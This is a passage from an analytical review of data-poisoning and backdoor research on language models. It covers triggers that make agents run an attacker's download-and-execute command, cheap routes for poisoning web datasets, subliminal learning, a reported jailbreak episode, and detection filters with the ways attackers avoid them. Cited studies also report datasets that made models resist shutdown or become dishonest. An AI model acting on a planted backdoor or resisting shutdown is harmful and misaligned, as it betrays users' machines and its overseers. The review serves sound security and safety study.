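Hu and colleagues went further in both respects. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of the open Qwen3 models, and then turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text and none of the post-training data. Post-training consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. The planted behaviour was writing a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the user's machine.

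They tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up naturally on a computer belonging to that company. For each test prompt they ran the agent 32 times, and the headline figure counts a prompt as a success if the malicious command appears in at least one of the 32 outputs. They also reported how often a single output contains it. These are the averages over three training runs, after all the post-training:

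| Model size | "anthropic" path, any of 32 tries | "anthropic" path, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend counting any success in 32 tries by arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for estimating the danger, but a user who met the trigger once would face the lower, per-try rate. The two columns for the rare string also show that successes were concentrated in certain prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

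The gap between the two triggers is hard to interpret because they were tested on different kinds of request. The prompts with an "anthropic" path asked for help setting up software, where downloading a script is natural. For the rare string, the researchers chose unrelated tasks and excluded any that involved downloading or installing. They also didn't run the poisoned models on setup requests with the word "anthropic" removed, so some of the 92.7% might be due to the type of request and not to the path. After post-training, the poisoned models gave the malicious command in at most 0.06% of outputs on the trigger-free prompts that the researchers did use. Models trained without any poison never produced it.

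The backdoor worked more often after clean fine-tuning than before it. In the 4-billion-weight models, success with the "anthropic" path averaged 30.2% straight after pretraining, with one run as low as 1.3%, and rose to 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning. The tests are written in a conversation format that the model learns only during fine-tuning. A developer could therefore test the pretrained model, find almost nothing, and end up with a backdoor that works most of the time after fine-tuning. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability and terminal skills, so those tests would not have raised suspicion.

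The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated a conversation in which the agent receives the trigger and replies with the malicious command. Others described the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. For the 4-billion-weight models and the "anthropic" path, the attack succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the conversations and 92.7% with the prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean examples of conversations overwrite a planted pattern of reply more easily than a planted association between two facts. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the result means that searching for text that looks like a chat transcript would miss the more effective form of poison.

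In other experiments, clean training did weaken poison. Souly and colleagues planted a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and then continued pretraining on clean text alone. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they had only three mixtures to compare, so they drew no firm conclusion.

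In contrast to the agent study, Graf and colleagues found that less of the poison's effect survived clean fine-tuning in their largest model than in their smallest. They pretrained models of between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on text containing short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured each model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gave to two statements that differed only in the company names. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, preference for the company the attacker favoured rose by about 19 percentage points after pretraining in both the smallest and the largest model. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of that increase remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

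Bigger models kept more of the poison in one study and less in the other, perhaps because the two teams planted different behaviours. A general preference between companies has no trigger, and almost any fine-tuning on helpful answers might shift it, whereas clean terminal tasks seldom touch a particular kind of file path. The form of the poison could matter too, since questions and answers resemble the imitation conversations that did badly in the agent study. Neither team planted the other's behaviour, so these explanations are guesses. The largest model in either study is also small by current standards, so extending either trend to a leading commercial model would be risky.

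### Count or percentage?

In the agent study, Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents, the number that was enough to produce gibberish, in five training runs covering all three model sizes. The malicious command never appeared. The 0.1% in their main experiments corresponds to about 500,000 documents.

This does not refute the idea that the count matters rather than the percentage, because the main experiments can't separate the two. Models of every size trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, so both were fixed. Better evidence comes from a few extra runs in which larger models had proportionally more clean text. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string as trigger, the success rate (again counting any of 32 tries) was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, so a constant count did not give constant success.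 But each figure comes from a single training run, and in the main experiments, runs that differed only in random seed sometimes gave results tens of percentage points apart.

The number of poisoned documents needed probably depends heavily on the behaviour. Repeating gibberish after a fixed phrase is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training could interfere. It is much harder to learn to write a particular command in response to a whole family of file paths, in a conversation format that never appeared in the poisoned data. It is not yet known whether the number stays constant across model sizes for harder behaviours, and "250 documents" is a poor summary of what an attacker needs in general.

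The percentage of poisoned data matters more for other outcomes. When Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the pretraining text without trying to plant a backdoor, the model's quality on clean text fell more as the corrupted share grew, as expected, since overall quality depends on the whole mixture. Clarke and colleagues also cite work by Rando and Tramèr on poisoning the human preferences used in post-training, where poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that worked whatever the harmful request.

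Adding clean data can make poison stronger. In the digit experiment, Clarke and colleagues tested whether the white patch would also affect the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training. A network trained on 500 patched digits, without any clean images of 0 to 4, classified 9.8% of these new patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. They found the same effect in a language model with 8 billion weights, using 5,000 poisoned examples that were lists of numbers with no German in them. Fine-tuning on these alone never made the model answer in German when a user gave a certain name, but adding 100,000 similar clean examples raised the rate to 72%. Training for longer on the poison alone did not have this effect.

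The bank's classifier helps to explain why. Its first weight, $w_1$, stayed at 4. If $w_1$ could move and every training example were poisoned, each update would lower $w_1$ by exactly as much as it raised $w_2$, and the poisoned payments would reach 0.982 with $w_1$ at 0 and $w_2$ at only 4. Clean examples keep $w_1$ near 4, so the whole change has to come from $w_2$, and the model ties the approval to the code.

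Clarke and colleagues express a similar idea in a regression model with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. The share $L$ of the planted trait that shows up when the trigger appears in an ordinary chat is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, if they match it exactly. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. Using the values that the researchers picked for illustration, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give an $L$ of about 0.03 by themselves and about 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. If $q$ is 0, clean data do not help at all.

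The equation matches the general shape of the results, but it can't explain why a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, mostly with LoRA and on fairly small models. But they undermine one obvious check on a suspicious batch of data, which is to train a model on that batch alone and see whether anything bad happens. The batch could pass and still create a backdoor once the developer mixed it with clean examples of the same kind.

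### Getting poison into web-scale datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do this in practice and found two ways that needed little skill or money.

One way to poison a dataset, described by NIST, is to buy expired domains that appear in its published list of image addresses. Everyone who uses such a list downloads the images afresh, sometimes years after its publication, and by then some of the domains have expired. In 2022 the researchers checked ten such datasets and calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a widely used collection. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten. The buyer could replace the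 images but not the captions published with the list.

The other uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles. The snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out almost to the minute when it will reach a given page, and change the page just beforehand. Volunteers typically repair the live article within minutes, but the bad text stays in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker might have been able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

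Hash checks can expose a replaced image just as they expose altered software, if the dataset's list includes a hash for each image. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers. The checks also flag harmless changes, such as resizing, because these alter an image's hash. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size.

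Wikipedia and lists of image links make up a small part of what a language model trains on. Most of the text comes from general crawls of the web. Graf and colleagues estimated that a comment planted on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. They found that 28.8% of the pages whose planted comments survived conversion to plain text passed simple rules about things like length and repetition. Of those, 40.4% passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the pages that passed both went on to pass a quality filter. In total, 5.5% of the poisoned pages got through all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so most of the rejections had nothing to do with the poison.

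At a 0.13% success rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. However, the comparison with the gibberish experiments makes the attack look easier than it is, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens. The 250 comments would contain only about 3% as much poisoned text as the same number of documents. Even if a short comment were as effective as a whole document, matching the 500,000 documents of the agent study would take nearly 400 million attempts. Hu and colleagues assumed that their documents would reach the training set.

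Some developers also have an AI model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived with their meaning intact. The easiest poison to plant in a laboratory may therefore be among the hardest to get through a real pipeline. Plain statements in ordinary prose, the form that worked best in the agent study, may be more likely to survive.

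Attackers can bypass the web crawl by targeting what developers download for post-training. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could cause coding agents to run malicious commands.

### The DeepSeek R1 episode

Pliny the Liberator supposedly poisoned DeepSeek R1, a major model, through the open web, and Banerjee and Aarne describe this as a real case. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator's February 2025 blog post, *Poison in the Pipeline*, gives the detailed account and calls the attack "Basilisk Venom".

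Pliny the Liberator's public repository held jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety training) for more than 25 models. In January 2025, users found that R1 would drop its restrictions if a prompt told it to look up what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then do the same to itself. The prompt worked without an internet connection. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that R1 must have learned the technique from the repository during training. They add that people in online discussions in July 2024 had predicted that planted text would take about six months to show up in new models.

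R1's training data may well have included the repository, because it was public and AI developers collect a great deal of code. But the post contains no training data and no statement from DeepSeek, and one of its two authors wrote the jailbreaks. The item it labels "Confirmation" refers to Figueroa's own post on X.

Other explanations would fit the same observations. R1 could have learned of Pliny's reputation from social media or news articles without training on the repository. The prompt could also have worked as an ordinary jailbreak, because telling a model to act as if it had no restrictions sometimes works regardless of whose name is attached. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would have tested this, but the post reports no such comparison. It also doesn't show how often the prompt succeeded, or whether it failed on models trained before the repository existed.

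Even if R1 did train on the repository, it is unclear whether anyone planted a backdoor. Pliny had published the jailbreaks for people to use, and training on them may make a model easier to jailbreak even if nobody intended to influence its training. The episode better supports the claim that public text about a model's weaknesses can end up in the next model than the claim that an attacker has successfully poisoned one. DeepSeek could search its training data to check whether R1 trained on the repository, but to find out whether the text caused the behaviour, it would have to train a comparable model without it.

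## Poisoned data that looks harmless

An investigator who suspects a particular document, such as Pliny the Liberator's repository, can search the training data for it. Otherwise, the investigator has to read the data and recognise the poisoned examples. How well this works depends on how much of the planted behaviour those examples show, which ranges from all of it to none.

### Poison in plain view

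The easiest poison to recognise contains both the trigger and the bad output. The documents that made models produce gibberish contained both, as did the bank's fraudulent-looking payments labelled "approve". Anyone who read one would see that something was wrong, even without knowing its purpose. A developer can also work backwards from the output. If an agent downloads a script from an unknown server, searching the training data for that server's address may turn up the documents responsible.

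Attackers can poison training data without mislabeling anything, a technique called *clean-label poisoning* that researchers first developed for image classifiers. Shafahi and colleagues demonstrated it in the 2018 paper *Poison Frogs*. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake one particular photograph of a fish for a dog. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog but the network's activations resemble those for the fish. When the developer trains the classifier on this correctly labeled picture, the classifier also learns to call the fish a dog.

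The attack needed only one altered image when the developer retrained just the final layer of an existing network. It needed about 50 when the developer trained the whole network, partly because that training changes the activations the attacker had matched. Saha and colleagues later used a similar idea to plant backdoors with correctly labeled images that did not show the trigger.

This kind of disguise is harder in text because replacing one word with another is always visible, while a pixel can change by an amount too small to see.

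### Poison that leaves out the behaviour

A training example affects the weights only through its gradient, so two texts that look nothing alike will change the weights in the same way if their gradients match. In *indirect poisoning*, an attacker could therefore leave the target behaviour out of the data and plant other text that pushes the weights in the same direction as examples of that behaviour would.

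Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, tried this on language models to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained on their data. They made secret prompts and responses from random tokens and planted text with gradients similar to those of the secrets. They then pretrained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch, with poison making up 0.003% of the training tokens. To test each model, they gave it the secret prompts and checked whether each token of the response was among its 20 most likely next tokens, which would happen about 0.04% of the time by chance. The rate was 20% in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest, and further training on a billion clean tokens did not lower these rates. A separate run with a single secret gave only 25% in the middle-sized model, so results may vary a good deal between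 secrets.

The trained models started from different random weights than the model used to prepare the poison, and the method also worked between models of different sizes. Planting the secret word for word worked better, but a developer can find and filter exact copies.

The poisoned text did not reveal its purpose, but it read like a jumble of words, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected every piece. Bouaziz and colleagues say it shares no run of tokens with the secret, yet the sample they print repeats three-word fragments of the secret's ending. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a response that never appears whole in its training data, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could get such text past a filter. They leave stealthier versions to future work.

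### Behaviour that a model infers

A model can also learn planted behaviour by drawing on what it already knows. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues introduced the term *inductive backdoor* for cases where a model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from its training examples instead of memorising them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests one of the earlier paper's datasets, which mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. An answer like that fits many people, and it takes many such answers together to identify Hitler.

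The 90 questions also asked for answers in an unusual format. After fine-tuning on the mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned.

A reviewer might notice the odd format, since it appears in all 90 examples. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found a trigger that nobody had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing something poisonous. The model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions. When they reworded the questions to mention the sea, it gave harmful answers in 8.7% of replies to someone bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of replies about making quick money in the maritime industry. The training data contained only recipes, so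 the model must have generalised from fish dishes to the sea, and from poisonous recipes to other harmful answers. But anyone who read the fish recipes would have found the poison. Neither dataset combines harmless-looking text with an unplanted trigger, which would be the hardest case for a reviewer.

An attempt to prevent the Hitler backdoor created new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. They aimed to tie the strange answers to this instruction. This worked well in nine of ten training runs when testers used no system prompt. When testers restored the training instruction, the models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. In some runs, even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona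 back.

### Subliminal learning

In all these cases, the poison has some connection to the planted behaviour, even if only through its gradient or a biography. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can also pass through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

The experiment uses two copies of one model. Researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, usually through a system prompt. They then have it produce lists of numbers, discard any output that isn't a plain list, and fine-tune the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it never saw the system prompt and its fine-tuning data never mentioned owls.

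In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated this with 30,000 lists per animal. Their Llama students, with 8 billion weights, named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time when the trait came from a system prompt. The effect was smaller in Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, and varied considerably between animals. The trait can also pass through computer code or written-out reasoning, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can too.

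Reading the lists more carefully doesn't seem to help. Hadley and Gultepe recount that Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the data and also showed a model many examples at once, but neither method identified the trait. The numbers do differ slightly from those of an unbiased model, or the student would have nothing to learn. Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. But an auditor would need the teacher model and knowledge of the candidate traits to find those positions.

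### Why shared weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights. The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent that lowers some loss *L*, such as one that is low when the model favours owls. The student then takes one small step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. By the theorem, the student's step will not raise *L* and will usually lower it.

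The reason is easiest to see if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the student's training inputs respond to a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, and gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$. The overlap between the two changes is

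$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. Since the teacher moved in the direction that lowers *L*, the student's move also lowers *L* or leaves it unchanged. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about.

If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs then doesn't move it specifically in the direction of $\Delta_T$, so the guarantee no longer holds.

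Even with shared weights, the overlap is zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the student's inputs. In the bank's simple classifier, for example, the backdoor sits in $w_2$, which has no effect on payments without the odd code, so a student that copied the classifier's decisions on those payments would learn nothing about the backdoor. If the code were instead a faint pattern across 1,000 inputs that ordinary payments also use, the backdoor would slightly shift the decisions on ordinary payments, and a student that copied those decisions would pick up some of the backdoor.

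Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, measured this in small image classifiers. They trained a teacher to read handwritten digits correctly but confuse trousers with sandals. They then trained students, which started from the same clean model as the teacher, to copy only its outputs for digits. With a simple, narrow network, the student confused trousers with sandals at about 41% of the teacher's rate, give or take 16 points. With convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, the students picked up almost none of the confusion.

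The theorem covers one small step, while real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee the two directions will stay aligned as training goes on. In a related experiment, Zhang and Chen found that students did worse once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. The students in the language experiments are also trained only on the tokens the teacher sampled, not on its full list of probabilities.

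In practice, subliminal learning from number lists mostly fails when the teacher and student come from different model families. This limits an outside attacker, who would need the same starting model as the victim. The limit matters little if the victim fine-tunes a public model, or if a company trains a new version of its own model on the old version's outputs.

### Log-linearity

Two explanations from 2026 go beyond the theorem, and they disagree about whether traits should pass between model families. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

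$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(p, r)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ represents the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ represents the exchange. Both are vectors with roughly 10,000 components, and the angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding components and adding the results. A trait such as loving owls corresponds to the direction given by $\phi$ with the owl prompt minus $\phi$ with no system prompt. Nearly every training example points slightly towards this direction or slightly away from it, even if it has nothing to do with owls.

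A dataset can carry a strong signal even when none of its individual examples does. Suppose each example is a vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions. A random vector of this kind typically has a component of about 0.01, positive or negative, in any given direction. If an attacker picks 10,000 examples that all have +0.01 in the owl direction, those components add up to 100. In any other given direction, the positives and negatives mostly cancel and leave about 1. No single example stands out, because 0.01 is an ordinary value. Real data is less tidy than this, but small tendencies can add up in the same way.

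The theory predicts that an attacker can choose poison from existing data instead of generating it. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on ordinary *preference data*, pairs of answers with one marked as better. They kept the pairs that pointed most strongly towards a trait. They also removed examples directly related to the trait, according to *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Syla and Li's (2026) notes on a lecture by one of the team. Models trained on the remaining pairs took on animal preferences, an evil persona, or a habit of answering in another language, even though all the selected text was in English.

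Log-linearity also predicts that these effects should transfer between model families, as long as different models have similar vectors $\psi$ for the same exchange. The effects of the selected preference data did transfer. It is then puzzling that number lists mostly don't work across families, since under the theory they are also examples that lean towards the teacher's trait. Perhaps text that people wrote draws on associations that most models share, while filtered number lists retain only one model's quirks.

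### Steering-vector distillation

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, look inside the model instead. A *steering vector* is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They argue that telling the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector slightly changes everything the teacher writes, and the student learns a similar vector because this helps it predict the teacher's output.

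Blank and colleagues tested this mainly on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, using 10,000 number lists. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the trait. When they undid the change along the learned vector in a trained student, more than half of the trait disappeared. The remainder suggests that the vector is only part of the mechanism, as they acknowledge.

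Their account predicts that a preference for an animal shouldn't transfer through number lists if steering, or adding a vector directly, can't make the model favour that animal. Across 16 animals, the effects of steering and transfer had a correlation of 0.75, and the four preferences that steering could not induce (for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. The account also predicts that traits won't transfer between model families, because different models represent the same concept with different activations. Consistent with this, a vector from the OLMo model made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict.

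Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the mechanism. They found that students learned a steering vector when the teacher's trait came from one, but not when it came from a system prompt, as it usually does. Part of their evidence is indirect, because they compared the students with a vector computed from requests to describe an animal, while Blank and colleagues used the shift that the system prompt caused. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried to train a steering vector directly on the prompted teacher's numbers, and this failed to pass on the trait, which is harder to dismiss. Blank and colleagues ran their main tests on other models, which might explain part of the disagreement. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because they also found that, in the Llama model Hadley and Gultepe used, steering predicted which traits would transfer.

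Hadley and Gultepe think that the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights. When they added the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights before the experiment, the trait transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. If the trait had been carried by meaningful associations, such as the link between cats and the number nine through their "nine lives", the noise should have weakened the transfer. Accidental connections would also explain why the student needs the same starting weights, since another model would have different ones.

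*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that full fine-tuning, where every weight can change, can pass on the trait as LoRA does. This required a suitable learning rate and far more data, up to a million number lists. Repeating the same 10,000 lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Blank and colleagues had also reported that subliminal learning works only with LoRA and fails under full fine-tuning, but that now looks like a result of how they ran the training.

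### Harmful to which model?

The number lists that give one model a preference for owls don't have that effect on a model from another family. Similarly, a model that had never read about Hitler could learn the 90 answers without adopting his persona. In such cases the harm depends on both the dataset and the model trained on it, so a reviewer can judge every example correctly and still approve a dangerous dataset. The reviewer may need to know which model the developer plans to train.

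Some effects carry over from one model to others. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that read more or less like ordinary post-training data but each cause one of eight unrelated behaviours. One of their methods was a version of Phantom Transfer, a poisoning technique based on subliminal learning. They searched with a single small model, but 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models they tried, as did 53% of the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

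Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick the resulting behaviour from a list of eight. The researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset caused 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading language model scored 86%, but many of its correct answers were resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

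### How realistic the experiments are

None of these experiments reproduces a full attack on a commercial model. *Winter Soldier* is the only one that planted its data during pretraining, and its models were small and briefly trained. Dubiński and colleagues used commercial models, but the poison made up a large part of the fine-tuning data in the recipe experiment and about 3% in the Hitler one. The subliminal experiments usually train the student on tens of thousands of teacher outputs and nothing else. Aden-Ali and colleagues began with real preference data, but an attacker copying them would have to control which examples the developer keeps. Ye and colleagues' datasets have only about 150 examples each, their effects are often modest, and some effects disappeared when the team repeated the training.

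The most realistic case was probably an accident. Ye and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a dataset for teaching business skills made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest. The company discovered this only after release. By this account, nobody had tampered with the data, so checking who supplied it would not have revealed the problem.

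## What inspecting the training data can find

A developer who has no reason to doubt a supplier has only the examples as evidence. The developer can search them for strange words, have a language model read them, or measure their effects inside a trained model. Most of these methods need either clean data for comparison or a good guess about what the attacker wants.

### Searching for odd words

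A word-frequency filter works much like SpamBayes. It compares how common each word is in the suspect dataset and in a clean reference dataset:

$$r(w) = \frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w) + 1/N}$$

Here $f$ is the word's share of the words in a dataset, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference dataset. The $1/N$ prevents division by zero when the reference lacks the word. Most words have a ratio near 1. Suppose a made-up trigger accounts for one word in 2,000 of the suspect data and never occurs in a reference of a million words. Its ratio is about 500, so the filter removes every example that contains it.

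*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on a published backdoor dataset whose trigger is the invented word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. It takes so little compute that it can run on almost any amount of text. But attackers can avoid it by building a trigger from common words, or by choosing a condition that no single word reveals, such as signs that code belongs to a government agency.

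### Review by a language model

A language model can check training data for meaning as well as unusual words. In the basic version that Draganov and colleagues tested, the reviewing model read up to 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and checked every example against the list. It caught all the BadMagick examples, with a false positive rate of 6%. In the informed version, the researchers replaced the list with a full description of the attack.

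No single example in the inductive-backdoor datasets by Betley and colleagues shows the planted behaviour. Informed review still caught 100% of the poison in two of them, the Hitler dataset and one built around Israeli dishes, with almost no false alarms. The word filter also caught all of the poison in the Hitler dataset, presumably because of the unusual answer format, but none in the Israeli dishes dataset.

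These results qualify Banerjee and Aarne's statement that they know of no technique that detects inductive backdoors, Phantom Transfer or subliminal learning. Inductive backdoors can be detected if the defender already knows what to look for. A defender who only suspects that something is wrong is in a much weaker position, and Draganov and colleagues report no results for reviewing these two datasets without that knowledge.

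Draganov and colleagues also rebuilt an attack in which a model learns to pass on the answer to a question through its choice of a flower. Each example looks innocent alone. A reviewing model that had the full code removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. The clean examples were ordinary multiple-choice questions, which made the test easier. They included no innocent requests to name a flower, which would have been the hardest to tell apart from the poison.

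### The arithmetic of scale

A filter that looks excellent on a few thousand examples can still let an attack through on a pretraining corpus. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a hypothetical model of 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens. They assume that 250 poisoned documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through on average. These would contain about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. Against a filter that catches 99%, 25,000 documents would be enough.

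This calculation leaves out false alarms, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. At 1,150 tokens per document, the corpus has about 87 billion documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag some 87 million clean documents along with the 250,000 poisoned ones. An investigator who opened flagged documents at random would read about 350 for every poisoned one they found.

At this rate, throwing away 0.1% of the corpus should barely affect the model's capability unless the filter tends to flag some rare and valuable kind of text, so Banerjee and Aarne's worry that false alarms will make the model less capable seems overstated. False alarms are a bigger problem for someone trying to find out whether an attack took place. With a false positive rate of 5%, closer to what Draganov and colleagues' filters had, the flagged pile would contain more than 17,000 clean documents for every poisoned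 one.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that 250 documents would be enough. The imaginary model is nearly 400 times larger than the largest model in the gibberish experiments, which had 13 billion weights. In the agent study, 250 documents never produced the malicious command, and that study's main experiments used about 500,000. If an attacker needed that many to survive a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, they would have to plant 500 million.

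The calculation also treats the documents as independent, but one attacker's documents will probably resemble each other. If one passes the filter, thousands of near-copies may pass too, and an investigator who finds one may find the rest by searching for similar text. A real campaign is therefore more likely to succeed or fail as a whole than the 99.9% figure implies.

### Clustering activations

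Poisoned examples that look normal when inspected may still be detectable from a network's activations. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network with a backdoor gives clean and poisoned images the same label based on different features. It labels a clean picture of a speed-limit sign as a speed limit because of how the sign looks, but gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because of the sticker. The two images should therefore produce different activations.

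Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Take the examples with one label, compress their activations to about ten numbers each, and split them into two clusters. Repeat for each label.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because the clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data. Clean data tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while data under a poisoned label split into a large clean cluster and a small poisoned one. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and see how it classified the examples left out. If it classified most of the examples labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the cluster was poisoned.

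In one test, Chen and colleagues took positive film reviews, added a made-up signature and labelled them negative. The method split the reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479. The most typical words in the smaller cluster included the signature, "good" and "fun", which would look suspicious in a set of negative reviews. With 10% of the reviews under that label poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean reviews perfectly. It was also almost perfect on handwritten digits, where clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate.

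In these tests, at least 10% of the examples with a given label were poisoned, and the trigger was obvious. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), activations for poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used activations in a different way. They gave each training example an outlier score and removed the examples that scored highest. For example $x_i$, the score is

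$$\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the list of activations for that example in a late layer, and $\bar{R}$ is the average over all examples with the same label. The vector $v$ is the *top singular vector*, the direction in which those examples differ from each other most. The score therefore measures how far an example lies from the average along that one direction.

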